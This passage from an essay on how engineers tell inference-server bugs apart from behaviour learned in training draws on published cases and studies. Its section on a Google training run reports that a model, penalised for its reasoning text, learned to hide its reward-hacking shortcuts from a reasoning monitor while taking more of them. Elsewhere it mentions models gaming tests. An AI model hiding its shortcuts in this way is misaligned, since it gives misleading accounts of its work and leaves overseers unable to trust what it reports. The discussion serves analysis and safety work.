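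The researchers then changed the data and repeated the training. Removing 30,000 of the 378,000 pairs reduced harmful answers by 63 percent, and swapping the labels on the same number of pairs reduced them by 78 percent. Leaving out the data from the worst four of the twenty models that had written the answers reduced them by 84 percent. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 in computing time. The mislabeled pairs meet both parts of the definition of a root cause for most of the behavior, because they explain what the model learned and removing them largely reverses it.

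The same approach has worked poorly on other behaviors. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, trained a small version of a later model, OLMo 3, on 25,000 examples and studied seven behaviors, including using bold text, expressing political leanings and telling users that their feelings are valid. They used several attribution methods to find the examples most responsible for each behavior, removed the top 10 or 25 percent, and trained again. For most behaviors, this worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2 percent of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 10 percent of the data did not make the model say it less. Even deleting all the bold formatting from the examples did not make the model use bold less.

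The methods did work when the researchers planted a cause. They trained a model on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless ones, and it gave misaligned answers 18.7 percent of the time. A language model that read the examples flagged 97 percent of the bad ones, and removing the examples it flagged cut the rate to zero. Of the seven behaviors the researchers had not planted, only refusing harmful requests clearly changed after filtering, which fits Goodfire's success with a closely related behavior.

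Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned most of these habits in an earlier stage of training, as part of an assistant's character, and that almost any examples of an assistant at work bring them out. Their suspicion is supported by the fact that training on programming problems alone produced six of the seven habits to some degree, all but refusal. Their small version may behave differently from a fully trained model. But if they are right, no separate set of examples causes these habits, and a search for one will fail however good the method is.

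Flattery may also be hard to trace to a few training examples. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) cites work by Blank and colleagues, who found that the causes of flattery were spread throughout a set of preference data, so filtering it out meant discarding much of the set. Even with complete records, OpenAI might not have found a small group of ratings responsible for GPT-4o's flattery.

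Researchers have also tried to connect features with data. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered features in well-behaved models, which produced misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time. They then searched a million web documents for text associated with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. They did not show that a model trained without such stories would lack the features. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and Jaburi (2026) ranked training examples by their effect on a feature instead of on a single answer. This performed about as well as older methods and used much less compute.

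Finding the examples responsible for a behavior may not explain how they caused it. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) identified examples that made models more misaligned but could not establish what those examples had in common. Wrong and assertive advice tended to have more influence, but selecting examples by those qualities worked less well than selecting them by influence score. Different methods can also point to different data, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

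Behavior learned through reinforcement learning, which OpenAI blamed for the goblins, is even harder to trace. Nautiyal taught a small model to answer "QZXBT" when it saw the nonsense word "frobnitz", using a few examples and then a bonus reward. The cause was known from a closely matched earlier experiment, in which training without the rewarded answers made the habit 15 to 35 percentage points less common, while removing the same number of other answers made no difference. Attribution methods picked out the right training steps more than four times as often as chance, but ranking the steps by the size of their effect on the weights, without any information about the habit, did about as well. When Nautiyal tried to identify the individual answers responsible, the results changed from one run to the next.

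In three training runs that differed only in their random numbers, the final model answered "QZXBT" to 100, 40 and 70 percent of the test prompts. OpenAI said in 2023 that training twice on the same data can produce models with noticeably different personalities and refusal habits. If an engineer removes a suspected cause, retrains the model once and sees a habit fall from 100 to 40 percent, the drop may therefore be due to the removal or only to different random numbers.

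## Cases that are partly inference bug and partly trained behavior

A chatbot can switch languages partway through an answer because of an inference bug or because of its training. This has happened in at least three systems, each time for a different reason.

| System | Symptom | Cause | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, January 2025 | Reasoning that mixed languages | Reinforcement learning | Trained behavior |
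| Claude, August 2025 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers | Misconfigured optimization on TPU servers | Inference bug |
| Codex, October 2025 | English that turned into fluent Korean | Bug in constrained sampling | Inference bug |

The Chinese company DeepSeek built R1-Zero to test whether reinforcement learning alone could teach a model to reason, without worked examples. The reward depended only on a correct final answer in the right format. It did not penalize mixing English and Chinese in the reasoning, which became hard to read. For R1, the version intended for users, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language. According to the company's 2025 paper, this made R1 slightly worse at solving problems.

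The counterfactual test separates these cases. If the same weights ran on a trusted implementation, the stray Thai and the Korean would disappear, but R1-Zero would still mix languages. However, R1-Zero was trained on answers that an inference engine generated, as models trained by reinforcement learning generally are, so an error in that engine can end up in the weights.

### When the inference engine and the training program disagree

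Reinforcement learning usually involves two programs. A fast inference engine writes the sample answers, often hundreds for each round of training. A separate training program then recalculates the probability of every token and updates the weights. Both programs use the same weights, so in theory they should get the same probabilities. But the engine generates tokens one at a time while the training program processes a finished answer all at once, and they round differently, so their probabilities differ. Qi, Liu and colleagues studied this difference, called the training-inference mismatch, in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025).

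The mismatch biases the update. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B. The training program gives each a probability of 50 percent, but the inference engine gives A 60 percent and B 40 percent. Out of 100 samples, about 60 will be A, so A influences the weights more than it should. The training program can correct this by multiplying each answer's influence by a ratio:

ratio = (probability according to the training program) / (probability according to the inference engine)

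Each A counts as 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.833 of an answer and each B as 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25, so the weighted total is 50 of each. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

The correction becomes unreliable for long answers, because the ratio for an answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the training program's probabilities were always 0.1 percent higher than the engine's, the ratio would be 2.7 after 1,000 tokens and 148 after 5,000. Real differences occur in both directions and partly cancel, but their combined effect still tends to grow with length, and one answer with a ratio of 100 can dominate an update. Engineers therefore cap the ratio or discard answers whose ratio exceeds a limit, which makes the updates steadier but brings back some of the bias.

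Qi and colleagues suspected that the real problem was bf16, the usual 16-bit format. An older format, fp16, also has 16 bits but uses ten of them for significant digits, where bf16 uses seven. This makes its steps eight times finer, so scores of 2.000 and 2.005, which tie in bf16, remain distinct. But fp16 has a much narrower range. The largest number it can hold is about 66,000, and very small adjustments to the weights can round to zero. To avoid that rounding, engineers multiply the adjustments by a large factor and divide by it afterward. In a comparison on one small model, the mismatch over whole answers was about 24 times smaller in fp16 than in bf16.

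The researchers then trained that model, which has 1.5 billion weights, on 1,460 mathematics problems. They chose problems it already solved in 20 to 80 percent of attempts, so a sound training method should bring its accuracy on them close to 100 percent. They ran the experiments in two training frameworks, VeRL and Oat.

| Method | Format | Highest accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, a common method, without correction | bf16 | 73% (VeRL), 84% (Oat) | Collapsed |
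| GRPO with a capped ratio for each token | bf16 | 82% (VeRL), 88% (Oat) | Collapsed |
| GRPO with a ratio for the whole answer, discarding extremes | bf16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Basic method with the plain ratio | fp16 | 99% | Stable |

A collapse means that accuracy rose and then fell as training continued. On AIME 2024, a set of difficult competition problems, the fp16 model also outscored the stable bf16 model, 39 percent to 34 percent.

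In the most telling experiment, the training program stayed in bf16 and only the inference engine's precision changed. With an fp32 engine, training no longer collapsed, although the engine ran nearly three times slower. In this setup, whether training ruined the weights depended on rounding in the inference engine.

Qi and colleagues have good reason to call the number format the root cause, since changing it stops the collapse. But correcting the ratio over whole answers also stopped the collapse with bf16, so the format is only one of the conditions for it. Part of the mechanism is also unexplained. Before each collapse, the mismatch grew until two programs with identical weights gave some tokens opposite probabilities, one near 1 and the other near 0. The researchers suspect a bias in the optimization but have not confirmed it. Fp16 also helped models with 14 and 30 billion weights, though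 the researchers expect its narrow range could cause trouble in extremely large ones.

### How a bug could outlive the engine that had it

Before this training, the number format had little effect on the model. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, it scored 29.9 percent on AIME 2024 in bf16, 30.9 percent in fp16 and 28.4 percent in fp32. Rounding errors did no measurable harm when the model answered questions, but they ruined it when they influenced its training. By the counterfactual test, the ruined model's mistakes are trained behavior, because its weights would give bad answers on any engine.

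Both programs in these experiments worked as designed, so this was not strictly an inference bug, but a real bug could affect the weights in the same way. For example, the engine that writes the training samples could have the fault that affected Claude in August 2025 and sometimes drop the most probable token. If the model gives a closing bracket a probability of 0.999 and a comma nearly all of the remaining 0.001, an engine that drops the bracket will almost always write the comma. If the model recovers and the answer still earns a high reward, training makes the misplaced comma more probable.

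The ratio protects against this only if the engine records the right probability. If it records the comma's probability after dropping the bracket, which is almost 1, the ratio for that token is about 0.001 and the answer has little effect on the update. If it records the model's original probability of 0.001, the ratio is 1 and the correction does nothing. A bug in the final choice of token could therefore go uncorrected even in a training program that corrects for every difference in probabilities.

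By the time customers saw the misplaced commas, the company might have replaced the faulty engine. Its engineers would run the weights on a reference implementation, see the same commas and search the rewards and training examples for a cause, but the explanation would be in the old engine's records.

The mismatch can also affect tests that use the training program as the reference implementation. Training adjusts the model's weights using the training program's calculations, but customers get their answers from the inference engine, and the best weights for one are not necessarily the best for the other. Qi and colleagues call this the deployment gap. An engineer who runs the test on the training program may therefore get slightly better answers than the live service gives, even though neither program contains a mistake.

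### A penalty on the wrong text

Google has documented a software error that changed a model's weights. Reinforcement learning often teaches models to take shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task, such as writing a program that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected answers. Developers can penalize these shortcuts, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied this penalty to the model's written reasoning.

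Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives measurements from a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26 percent, while words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

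If the signs fairly measure the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent ones rose from about 11 to 46, while openly mentioned ones fell from 89 to 80, a much smaller drop than 61 percent. The model may have learned to discuss its shortcuts more briefly or in more innocent words, or it may have stopped writing about shortcuts it had rejected. Either way, someone monitoring the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest.

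Google also examined a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, in which the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about shortcuts. It is weaker evidence about the shortcuts themselves, which may have become more common simply because the model had more practice at earning rewards. Dragan and Popa use the accident to illustrate why Google does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

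The accident began with a programming mistake that made software process text it should have left alone. Correcting the software would not have repaired the model, because the habit of keeping quiet was already in its weights. Nor would correcting Anthropic's training software have removed the wrong answer, 48, that Claude Opus 4.6 memorized because the software had stored it as correct. Both are trained behaviors caused by software bugs.

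### The stray character in DeepSeek-V3.1

DeepSeek released its V3.1 model in August 2025. In *Deepseek3.1 bugs*, a programmer using it in the code editor Cursor complained that the Chinese character 极 ("extreme") often appeared in file paths. One extra character in a path can make a program look for a file that doesn't exist.

On September 22, DeepSeek (2025) replaced the model with V3.1-Terminus, advertising "no more random chars" and fewer mix-ups of Chinese and English. The company did not say what had caused the problems. The programmer on Cursor's forum wrote that Terminus had fixed the bug, but was still waiting for Cursor to offer the new version, so the programmer may only have been repeating DeepSeek's announcement.

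The available evidence points more toward the weights. DeepSeek published new weights along with the fix, which it would not have needed to do for a fault in its own servers. The forum report also describes one recurring character. An engine that picked the wrong token numbers or added random errors to the scores would have produced a variety of stray characters, as Claude's faulty TPU servers did.

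A fault in the surrounding software is still possible. DeepSeek's release notes for V3.1 list 840 billion tokens of additional training, a new configuration for splitting text into tokens, and a new template for formatting conversations. A company that served the new weights with the old files would have given the model slightly wrong input. But that would probably have caused more than one kind of error, and DeepSeek presumably used the right files on its own service.

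Since the weights of V3.1 are public, anyone with enough chips can run them in a reference implementation on the text that came before a broken path and look up the probability of 极 as the next token. A probability of 20 percent would show that the weights cause the error, and one near zero would rule them out.

A result of 0.1 percent would be harder to interpret. At that rate, a program of 1,000 tokens would have a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing at least one stray character if the engine sampled from the full distribution. With top-p sampling at 0.95, it would contain none, as long as more likely tokens always made up at least 95 percent of the probability. The errors would therefore depend on both the probability learned in training and the sampling setting. Two companies could serve identical weights without any bug, and only the one sampling from the full distribution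 would get complaints.

### Gemini's self-reproach

In the summer of 2025, Google's Gemini sometimes responded to failure by insulting itself. Engadget reports that in June a user saw it write that it had made too many mistakes to be trusted, then delete the code it had created. PC Gamer describes a longer outburst in which Gemini called itself a disgrace to its profession, its species and all possible universes, then repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times. On August 7, Logan Kilpatrick, who leads Google's AI Studio product, called this "an annoying infinite looping bug". According to Windows Central, a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Ars Technica that the company had made interim updates while it worked on a full fix. Google does not appear to have published a cause.

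Kilpatrick's description fits the repetition better than the despair. Once a phrase has occurred several times, a language model becomes increasingly likely to repeat it. For even a 50 percent chance of 86 repetitions in a row, the probability of continuing the loop must be about 99 percent each time (0.5^(1/86)). An unsuitable sampling setting can cause this, as Holtzman and colleagues showed with GPT-2, and so can poor training for long conversations. But a looping bug doesn't explain why the repeated sentence was a self-accusation.

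In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models tasks that included impossible number puzzles, rejected every answer, and had another model rate the frustration in each response from 0 to 10. More than 70 percent of eight-turn conversations with the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's family of open models, reached a score of 5 or higher, compared with less than 1 percent for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemini 2.5 Flash also fell into spirals of self-criticism, but its text remained coherent.

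To find where the frustration came from, the researchers compared Gemma before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. They cut off frustrated answers early, while the tone was still neutral, and had each version continue them. High frustration appeared in about 30 of the finished assistant's 500 continuations (6 percent) and about 10 of the earlier version's 500 (2 percent). All of these continuations started from the same ten answers, so the exact rates are uncertain. Assistant training had the opposite effect on two other families of open models, Qwen and OLMo.

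Another experiment gives stronger evidence that the weights matter. The researchers trained Gemma further on 280 pairs of responses to number puzzles, always marking the calm response as preferred. The share of highly frustrated responses fell from 35 to 0.3 percent. Changing the weights was therefore enough to nearly eliminate the behavior, but the experiment doesn't show which part of Google's training had produced it.

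Nobody outside Google can do the same with Gemini. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had completed only the first stage of training, on general text, and gave them supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. On most safety tests, these models behaved much like the finished products. In a follow-up, Google DeepMind lists negative emotion among the traits that the fine-tuned Gemini has and other companies' models lack. This evidence is indirect, because these models are newer than the one that called itself a disgrace, but it suggests that the despair came from the training examples.

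The harness probably affected how often users saw this behavior. When Soligo and colleagues repeatedly rejected Gemma's answers, its average frustration rose from 1.5 in the first turn to 5.5 in the eighth. A coding assistant that sends each failed test back to the model creates much the same situation. A harness that stopped after three failures and asked the user for help would hide most of the problem without changing the weights.

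Gentler instructions might also help. When the researchers told Gemma that it was naturally calm and encouraged it after each rejection, its average score in three-turn conversations fell from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5 percent of responses still reached 5. If Google's interim updates were instructions like these, they would have made the outbursts rarer without ending them.

Gemini's self-reproach was therefore almost certainly a trained behavior that repeated failures brought out. The endless repetition may have been part of that behavior or may have had a separate cause in the software. Calling all of it a bug was fair in the everyday sense that Google didn't want it, but users could easily have taken the word to mean that the model itself was fine.

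### Compressed weights

When weights are compressed, it is hard to decide which weights the test should use. A provider can save memory by storing each weight in four bits instead of 16. Four bits allow only 16 values. If these run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.234 is rounded to 0.2. A model with 70 billion weights then needs 35 gigabytes instead of 140 and fits on one H100 chip instead of two. The answers usually remain similar, but some get worse.

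Suppose customers complain about bad answers from a model whose weights were compressed by rounding. If an engineer runs the original weights on a reference implementation, the bad answers disappear, so the cause is in the infrastructure. If the engineer runs the compressed weights instead, the bad answers persist and look like trained behavior, even though training didn't produce the rounded numbers. It makes more sense to classify the failure as an infrastructure problem, because the provider compressed the weights after training and can undo that without retraining the model.

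But the software worked as intended. The provider chose compression to save money, just as Anthropic chose a lower default effort for Claude Code. Whether customers can fairly complain depends on what the provider told them. In the audit by Karvonen and colleagues, Silicon Flow served the eight-bit model it advertised. A company that served the same eight-bit model but advertised the original would be misleading its customers, even though the two services would give identical answers.

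Some developers also round the weights during training so that the model learns to work with the less precise numbers. The compressed version of such a model is the one the developer meant to release, so an engineer who ran it at full precision would be testing a different version. If a company compresses the model only when generating training samples, the training-inference mismatch grows, and a measure meant to save computing time can affect the finished model's weights.

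### What remains of the distinction

The distinction between inference bugs and trained behavior is valid as a description of where a failure is now, and that location determines the repair. Engineers can fix an infrastructure fault without changing the model. They can work around a trained behavior with instructions or sampling rules, but removing it requires different weights. To get those, they can retrain the model or return to an older version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

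A failure in a model's weights may have come from an inference bug during training. If the failure persists on the reference implementation, engineers can rule out the current servers as the cause, but not the inference engine that generated the training samples months earlier or the software that scored them. They can check those only if they kept the version of each program and the probabilities it recorded. Without these records, they could not tell an old inference bug from a poorly chosen reward, because either could train the same behavior into the weights.

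Some failures happen only when both causes are present. If the weights gave DeepSeek's stray character a small probability, and it reached users only because the sampling rule was permissive, changing either one would remove it. The antisemitic posts that Grok wrote in July 2025 similarly seem to have depended on both its instructions and its weights. In such cases, which cause was responsible matters less than what each repair would achieve. A stricter sampling rule can take effect the same day but protects only the services that adopt it, while new weights take longer but protect everyone who runs them.

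## Why inference bugs are easier to explain than trained behavior

Anthropic traced Claude's dropped tokens to one operation in one compiler. OpenAI traced ChatGPT's goblins to one reward but never explained why that reward favored goblins. Such contrasts suggest a general claim, that infrastructure failures are easier to explain than behavioral ones. The argument for it has five premises:

1. Inference has an exact standard of correctness, the computation that the weights define. Good behavior has only a partial written standard.
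2. Companies log changes to their infrastructure and can reverse them one at a time.
3. Engineers can test components alone until they have a reproducer.
4. Testing a suspected cause in the infrastructure means rerunning a request. Testing one in the training means retraining the model.
5. The cause of an inference bug is a particular piece of code, while a learned tendency comes from data, rewards and weights together.

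The documented cases include a counterexample to each premise.

### Knowing the right answer

In *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs*, Zeller (2003) distinguishes causes from errors. A cause is something without which the failure would not have happened, and engineers can find it by experiment. An error is a deviation from what is correct, so recognizing one requires a specification. Zeller writes that there are "no errors, only surprises" without a formal specification.

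The weights specify what an inference engine should compute. Anthropic, quoted by InfoQ, says it has "strict equivalence standards" for Claude on different chips. The weights determine every intermediate number as well as the final probabilities, which makes a fault much easier to locate. If the engine runs 1,000 kernels for each token and one is faulty, engineers can compare the live service with the reference implementation after the 500th kernel. Whether the numbers match shows which half contains the fault. By halving the range each time, the engineers find the kernel in about ten comparisons, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

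Nobody can trace flattery to its source this way, because no document gives the correct strength of a feature halfway through the model's calculation. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, already warned against flattery when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o, but it did not specify how much praise is too much.

Rounding makes the standard for inference slightly inexact, but engineers can allow for that with a tolerance. The premise also covers only inference bugs. Claude Code's lower default effort was a harness fault, and no calculation could have shown that "medium" was wrong. Some trained behaviors do violate an exact standard, such as when Claude said that a triangle with an area of 24 had an area of 48.

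### Undoing changes

Version-control software records every change to the code. If last week's version worked and today's doesn't, engineers can undo half of the changes made since then, test again, and continue with the half that contains the fault. With 64 changes, this takes six tests, provided that one change is responsible and the test is reliable. Zeller developed an automated form of this search, called delta debugging, which also works on a program's input and internal state.

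OpenAI's Codex team had such records and reviewed more than 100 code changes, but found no single cause. It lacked a test that clearly separated good versions from bad ones. Fitch had such a test, a calculation that ran 11 times slower than it should have, and months later could trace the fault to a particular release.

Overlapping changes also make the cause harder to find. The three changes to Claude Code affected different users at different times, which Anthropic said looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation". But each change had a date, and Anthropic could undo each one separately.

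Companies also keep records of training, so the difference is partly one of degree. OpenAI knew what it had changed in the flattering GPT-4o update, but it rolled back all the changes at once, so the rollback couldn't show which one caused the flattery. Gradual changes are even harder to trace. OpenAI contrasts the goblin mentions, which "crept in subtly", with model bugs that cause a sudden drop in a test score and "point back to a specific change".

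Even in ordinary operations, engineers often end an incident without reversing its cause. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined severe incidents at Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models. Rollbacks ended 15.2 percent of them and improvised measures ended 22.4 percent, while 19.7 percent ended on their own. When a failure goes away by itself, its disappearance doesn't confirm the recorded diagnosis.

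### Isolating the fault

The compiler bug in Claude's sampling code behaved differently when engineers turned on debugging tools, but they still isolated it in a reproducer.

Such work has become easier. In SemiAnalysis' *Finding miscompiles for fun not profit*, a programmer describes using Codex and Claude to look for bugs in ptxas, a compiler for Nvidia's GPUs. The programmer expected to find a handful after a few weeks, but within three days had found 40 short programs that ptxas translated incorrectly. A week later there were about 80, though some probably shared an underlying bug. Engineers have more reason to blame a compiler now than in 2003, when Zeller, who had found only two compiler defects in a 20-year career, listed "the compiler doesn't work" among the excuses of young programmers.

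However, finding a bug does not by itself explain a failure. As Zeller points out, a defect causes a failure only if the program runs the faulty code under conditions that trigger an error and that error reaches the output. None of the 80 programs shows that ptxas ever caused a chatbot to give a bad answer. To show that, engineers would have to replace the badly translated code and see the bad answers stop.

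Engineers can also test individual parts of the training process separately, such as OpenAI's Nerdy reward. They could alter answers and score them to see what the reward favors, but this wouldn't show what a model would learn from thousands of such scores.

### The price of testing an idea

Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, and training takes about six. Training a model on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes as much computation as 45 billion requests of 1,000 tokens each. Engineers may need to repeat only a late stage of training, but even a stage with one billion tokens takes as much computation as three million such requests.

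Rare faults are the best counterexample to the claim that inference bugs are easier to explain than trained behavior. Detecting Claude's routing fault at its original rate by comparing success rates could have taken about 98 billion tokens, if each coding task used as many tokens as in early releases of Qwen Code. Even if the servers saved 90 percent of the work by reusing stored results, this would take about three times as much computation as repeating the one-billion-token stage of training.

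Once engineers can reliably reproduce an inference bug, testing another idea about its cause can take a single request. Testing each new idea about training takes another training run, and probably several, because chance alone can change how strong a habit becomes, as it did in Nautiyal's experiment.

Some experiments on trained behavior are easy to run, such as deleting a line from the prompt or steering a feature. They can show what triggers the behavior in the finished model, but not which part of training produced it.

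### Local and scattered causes

Some bugs have no single location. The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning, for example, involved Claude Code, the API and the thinking feature. Chen and colleagues found that code bugs caused 21.5 percent of the incidents they studied. Nearly three in ten of those code-bug incidents, or 6.3 percent of all incidents, came from bugs that required changes to several services.

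Trained behavior can sometimes be traced to a cause, as when OpenAI traced the goblins, a learned habit, to one reward. But the reward seems only to have started the habit, which no longer depended on the Nerdy personality by GPT-5.5. Deleting a reward doesn't change the existing weights, so it doesn't remove a habit from the service the way deleting faulty code removes a bug.

Of the five premises, the one about cost matters most. If retraining a model cost as little as rerunning a request, engineers could remove rewards and groups of examples one at a time, just as they now undo code changes. Finding a scattered cause would then take more trials but would be possible. Engineers would still lack an exact standard, so they would have to judge whether each new model behaved well.

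### Which failures companies explain in public

The argument so far relies on published cases, and companies choose which cases to publish. Suppose engineers at a company investigate 100 inference bugs and 100 trained behaviors and explain half of each. The company publishes 45 of the 50 explained bugs but only five of the 50 unexplained ones, because the unexplained bugs disappeared before many people noticed them. Trained behaviors last until a new model replaces the old one, so users keep asking about them, and the company publishes half of the explained behaviors and half of the unexplained ones. Of the published cases, 90 percent of the bugs but only 50 percent of the behaviors have an explanation, although both were equally hard to explain.

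Anthropic wrote in its 2025 postmortem, quoted by Willison, that it does not usually share so much technical detail. USENIX, an association of computing professionals, warns that public incident reports may be biased or incomplete.

Companies publish reports on some failures they can't explain. According to *Verica Launches Database for Sharing IT Incident Reports*, only a quarter of the reports in the VOID, a large public collection, identify a root cause. But customers notice when a website is down, so its owner has to say something. A company whose chatbot gives slightly worse answers can wait until it has a diagnosis.

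Companies may also prefer to blame code. A bug sounds like an accident that is now over, while a bad tendency in the weights casts doubt on the product. Nolan wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public when Anthropic published its postmortem on Claude Code in April 2026. Explaining a bug doesn't necessarily restore trust, however. One user quoted in the same article appreciated the postmortem but did not believe all the problems were over.

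There is also evidence against this suspicion. OpenAI published self-critical accounts of the goblins and of GPT-4o's flattery, and Anthropic admitted that lowering Claude Code's effort was a bad decision. Blaming the model can also be convenient. When users called GPT-4 lazy in 2023, OpenAI said that model behavior can be unpredictable, which spared it from naming a cause.

### Measuring the effect of selection

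Researchers could measure the effect of selection if companies registered each failure before anyone knew its cause. After a year, independent reviewers would count how many failures of each kind had an explanation that met the same standard.

Internal records are the closest existing substitute, but the published studies cannot settle whether inference bugs are easier to explain. Chen and colleagues analyzed in detail only incidents that already had a detailed root cause analysis, so every incident in that analysis had an explanation. About 10.7 percent involved worse answers, but trained behavior is not one of the study's five categories of cause. Some incidents caused by trained behavior may have been classified as customers' mistakes, because engineers sometimes ended an incident by advising customers to rewrite their prompts or switch to a more stable model.

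*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) avoided that filter by including all 156 severe incidents at a Microsoft inference service from April to June 2025. But it sorted them into four categories of cause, none of which was "unknown". At least 155 of the incidents produced an error code. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about servers that return bad answers while appearing to work, as Claude's did.

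The dataset *LLM Service Outages and Incident Reports* (2024) collects notices from the status pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI up to August 2024. Researchers could use it to count how often the companies published a cause after a notice about bad answers. That count would miss failures the companies never acknowledged, but outside monitoring could reveal some of them. Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes in other services this way.

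Researchers could avoid selection by planting inference bugs in some copies of a service and unwanted habits in others, then giving teams of engineers equal time and computing power to explain them. This experiment might still make trained behavior look easier to explain than it is, because Rosser and Lee's methods easily found planted training examples but mostly failed to find the causes of ordinary habits.

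New reporting laws are unlikely to provide the missing cases. The European Union requires serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruptions of critical infrastructure, to be reported within two to 15 days, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). California's and New York's laws cover a narrower set of safety incidents, including loss of control that causes injury or death. These laws would not normally cover a chatbot writing worse code for a month or repeatedly mentioning goblins. Sidhu and colleagues also found no widely used system for reporting near misses with AI, although other high-risk industries have them.

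For the failures that do qualify, CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, has proposed an independent agency that would investigate root causes. The agency would need evidence that companies rarely publish. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists activity logs, system documentation, access to the system, and information about the tools the AI used. Without this evidence, researchers depend on companies' own accounts. For example, Ezell and colleagues rely on xAI's statement when they attribute Grok's remarks about "white genocide" to a faulty system prompt.

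### Comparing explanations of equal depth

Another objection is that the comparison sets a higher standard for explaining trained behavior. "This kernel was wrong" counts as a full explanation of a bug, but an explanation of a trained behavior is expected to show why the model learned it. "This reward favored it" may be the fair counterpart to the kernel explanation.

| Question | Claude's dropped tokens | ChatGPT's goblins |
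|---|---|---|
| What went wrong in the answer? | The engine discarded the most probable token | The weights made creature words too probable |
| What led to that? | New sampling code exposed a compiler bug | A reward favored answers with creatures |
| Did reversing it end the failure? | Yes, on Haiku 3.5 | OpenAI published no such test |
| Why did it have that effect? | The compiler produced wrong results in certain conditions | OpenAI did not explain why the reward favored creatures or why the habit spread |

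The objection is partly right, because the two explanations look similar in the first two rows. But even when the two explanations are equally deep, the one for the dropped tokens is better supported, because Anthropic confirmed it by reversing the change.

Philosophers and computer scientists make a related distinction. *Causality-Based Fault Localization* (2026) separates actual causality, or why a particular event happened, from general causal relationships, which help predict future events. The faulty kernel explains a particular event. Why rewards for a playful style produce verbal tics is a general question. The equivalent question for bugs would be why compilers mistranslate some programs and not others, which nobody expects a postmortem to answer.

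Even a bug report can have too little detail for its readers. In the forum thread *Can someone explain to me what went wrong with ChatGPT?*, a reader asked what OpenAI's sentence about inference kernels meant. One person who replied thought "kernel" meant the core of an operating system. OpenAI's engineers evidently knew enough to repair the service, but outsiders could not have used the explanation to check their own systems.

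Bug investigations can also look for causes beyond the faulty code. Ezell and colleagues describe a method from aviation that traces an accident from a person's mistake through working conditions and supervision to the organization. An investigator applying it to Claude would ask why Anthropic removed a workaround without discovering what else it was hiding, and why the company's tests missed the result. Anthropic answered some of these questions, but such answers depend on judgment, much as explanations of trained behavior do.

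A deeper explanation is still worth demanding when the cause is in training. Engineers can repair a kernel without knowing why a programmer wrote it badly, but if they know only that a reward favored goblins, they can't predict what else the model learned from it. OpenAI had to search further to find the other creatures.

### What a fix proves

Fixing an inference bug restores the computation that the weights define. Results from earlier tests of the model then apply to the service again, as long as the engineers ran those tests on a correct implementation. The fix reveals nothing new about how the model tends to behave.

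Fixing an inference bug restores the model's trained behavior, including its flaws. Nolan reports that in tests by the security company Veracode, Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52 percent of coding tasks, compared with 51 percent for Opus 4.1, 50 percent for Sonnet 4.5, and around 30 percent for OpenAI's models. The similar figures for the three Claude models suggest a lasting tendency. Even if Anthropic's April 2026 repairs to Claude Code fixed its forgetfulness, they gave no reason to expect the vulnerability rate to fall.

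A bug fix can also be too narrow. Zeller warns that it may end one failure but leave related ones, and recommends the most general fix available. Anthropic's December 2024 workaround stopped the engine from dropping tokens but left two underlying problems unfixed. Engineers can guard against this by running thousands of new inputs through the repaired kernel, because the reference implementation provides the right answer to each.

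Showing that a prompt change or retraining worked takes different evidence than showing that an inference bug is fixed, because the new behavior has to hold on inputs that nobody tried, and no reference implementation can provide the right answers. Suppose a company retrains a model to stop flattering users and finds no flattery in 3,000 test conversations. It can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.1 percent in conversations like those it tested (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05). With ten million such conversations a day, that still allows up to 10,000 failures a day. The calculation doesn't apply to unfamiliar kinds of conversation, such as one where a user returns to the same delusion every day for a month.

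Retraining also creates new weights, so the company has to repeat its other tests. A model that flatters less may have become rude, or worse at mathematics. Returning to an older model avoids this problem. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o resembled a bug fix in this respect, because the company already knew how the earlier version behaved with millions of users.

A harness fix can restore an old setting or introduce a new one. When Anthropic returned Opus 4.6 to high effort, it restored a setting customers had used before, and presumably the long waits that had led to the original change. For Opus 4.7, it chose a new default, "xhigh", which needed its own tests.

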